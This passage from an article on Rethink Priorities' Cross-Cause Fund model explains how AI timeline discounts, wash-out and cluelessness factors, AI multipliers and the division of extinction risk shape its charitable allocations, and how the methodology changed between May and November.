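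However, Davis varied only the discount, and an earlier arrival of AI could also bring forward the end of the risk period and make some of the AI fund's own grants take effect too late. The test shows that the allocation isn't very sensitive to the discount, which stands in for a timeline, but the modellers would have to move the arrival date throughout the model to see the full effect.

Rethink Priorities uses timelines more directly in its advice on when to give. It suggests that donors give more now if they are concerned about AI safety, or if they think transformative AI is unlikely within ten years. Others might save a good part of their money, because AI could produce large investment returns and new opportunities to do good. But saving has risks, including market crashes and governments seizing the gains.

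### What changed by November

By mid-November 2026, Rethink Priorities had revised several of these inputs on its methodology page.

| Input | At launch in May | In November |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each period | One time discount | A wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor |
| Effect of AI | A discount on all non-AI funds | A multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
| Extinction caused by AI | Part of the discount | Modelled separately |
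| Life-years of people born later | Counted with other human life-years | A separate weight |
| Distrust of extreme results | Part of the attitude to risk | A separate setting |
| Methods of combining worldviews | Nine | Six |

The wash-out factor allows for a fund's effects fading over time, or for the future being smaller than the estimates assume. The cluelessness factor is for donors who think any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. Both factors range from 0 to 1 in each period. In May, donors had to use a single number to express both doubts, as well as the moral view that only people alive today matter. After the launch, Duffy said that the time discounts did a poor job of separating cluelessness from that moral view. Donors can now express the moral view directly through the new weight for people born later.

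The wash-out factor also makes persistence one of the worldview settings. But it applies to a period rather than to a fund, so a donor can't use it to express the view that arms treaties will lapse sooner than vaccine research goes out of date. Such differences have to be built into each fund's simulations. If the simulations already include fading effects, a low wash-out factor counts the fading twice.

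One factor still covers everything after year 500. Duffy had suggested in May that the discount in year 501 should differ from the discount a million years from now, and that nobody has good intuitions about an average for the whole period.

Separate AI multipliers can account for Leong's point about biosecurity. They can also reflect ways AI might make a fund more effective, such as by speeding up research. The Cross-Cause Fund now uses the same multipliers in every worldview, whereas in the launch post the discount depended on how likely each worldview considered an AI catastrophe.

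Rethink Priorities has given three different descriptions of what the AI adjustment covers. The launch post defined it as the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, and Nenadov Webster repeated this definition after the fund's first round of grants. Davis included both extinction and work that AI makes pointless. The November page leaves extinction out, because the model accounts for it elsewhere.

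This difference changes what the multiplier should be. Suppose, for illustration, that the original 40% included a 15% chance of extinction. The multiplier for everything else should then be 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71. A modeller who kept 0.6 and also modelled the 15% separately would count extinction twice and get 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. The methodology page doesn't say how the new multipliers relate to the old 40%.

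### Dividing extinction risk among three funds

Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the shares of extinction risk assigned to AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons can shift much of the allocation, and the March scores show why. Sentinel Bio scores only about 1% higher than the nuclear fund, yet it gets the whole of a $10 million budget under a single worldview. If the modellers raised nuclear weapons' share of extinction risk by a fiftieth, say from 5% to 5.1%, and the nuclear fund's score rose in proportion, the nuclear fund would get it all instead.

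Larger budgets weaken this effect, because diminishing returns spread the money over several funds. A high AI discount strengthens it. With a 90% discount, all three scores in the table are within 2% of each other, so their order depends on differences far too small to estimate. The fraction of each risk that a grant removes is just as uncertain and has the same effect on the scores. Rethink Priorities therefore tells donors that it has less confidence in the split among these three funds than in the other splits.

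Many of the inputs are judgement calls, and Laing argued that this makes the modellers' backgrounds important. Laing thought the team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that nobody on it had a special interest in global health. Davis disputed this and asked critics to name specific inputs that looked biased. Davis also argued that the effects of some inputs are so hard to predict that nobody could use them to steer the result. For example, few people would have guessed that raising the AI discount takes money away from catastrophic risks. But an input with unpredictable effects can still be wrong, even if nobody chose it to favour a cause.

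A detailed sensitivity analysis would help. Duffy said in May that one would come out soon, but in mid-November Rethink Priorities was still preparing it. The organisation keeps a public log of changes to the model and says that its allocations will continue to change. It also advises donors not to treat the allocations as correct to the nearest percentage point, because many nearby splits are probably just as defensible.
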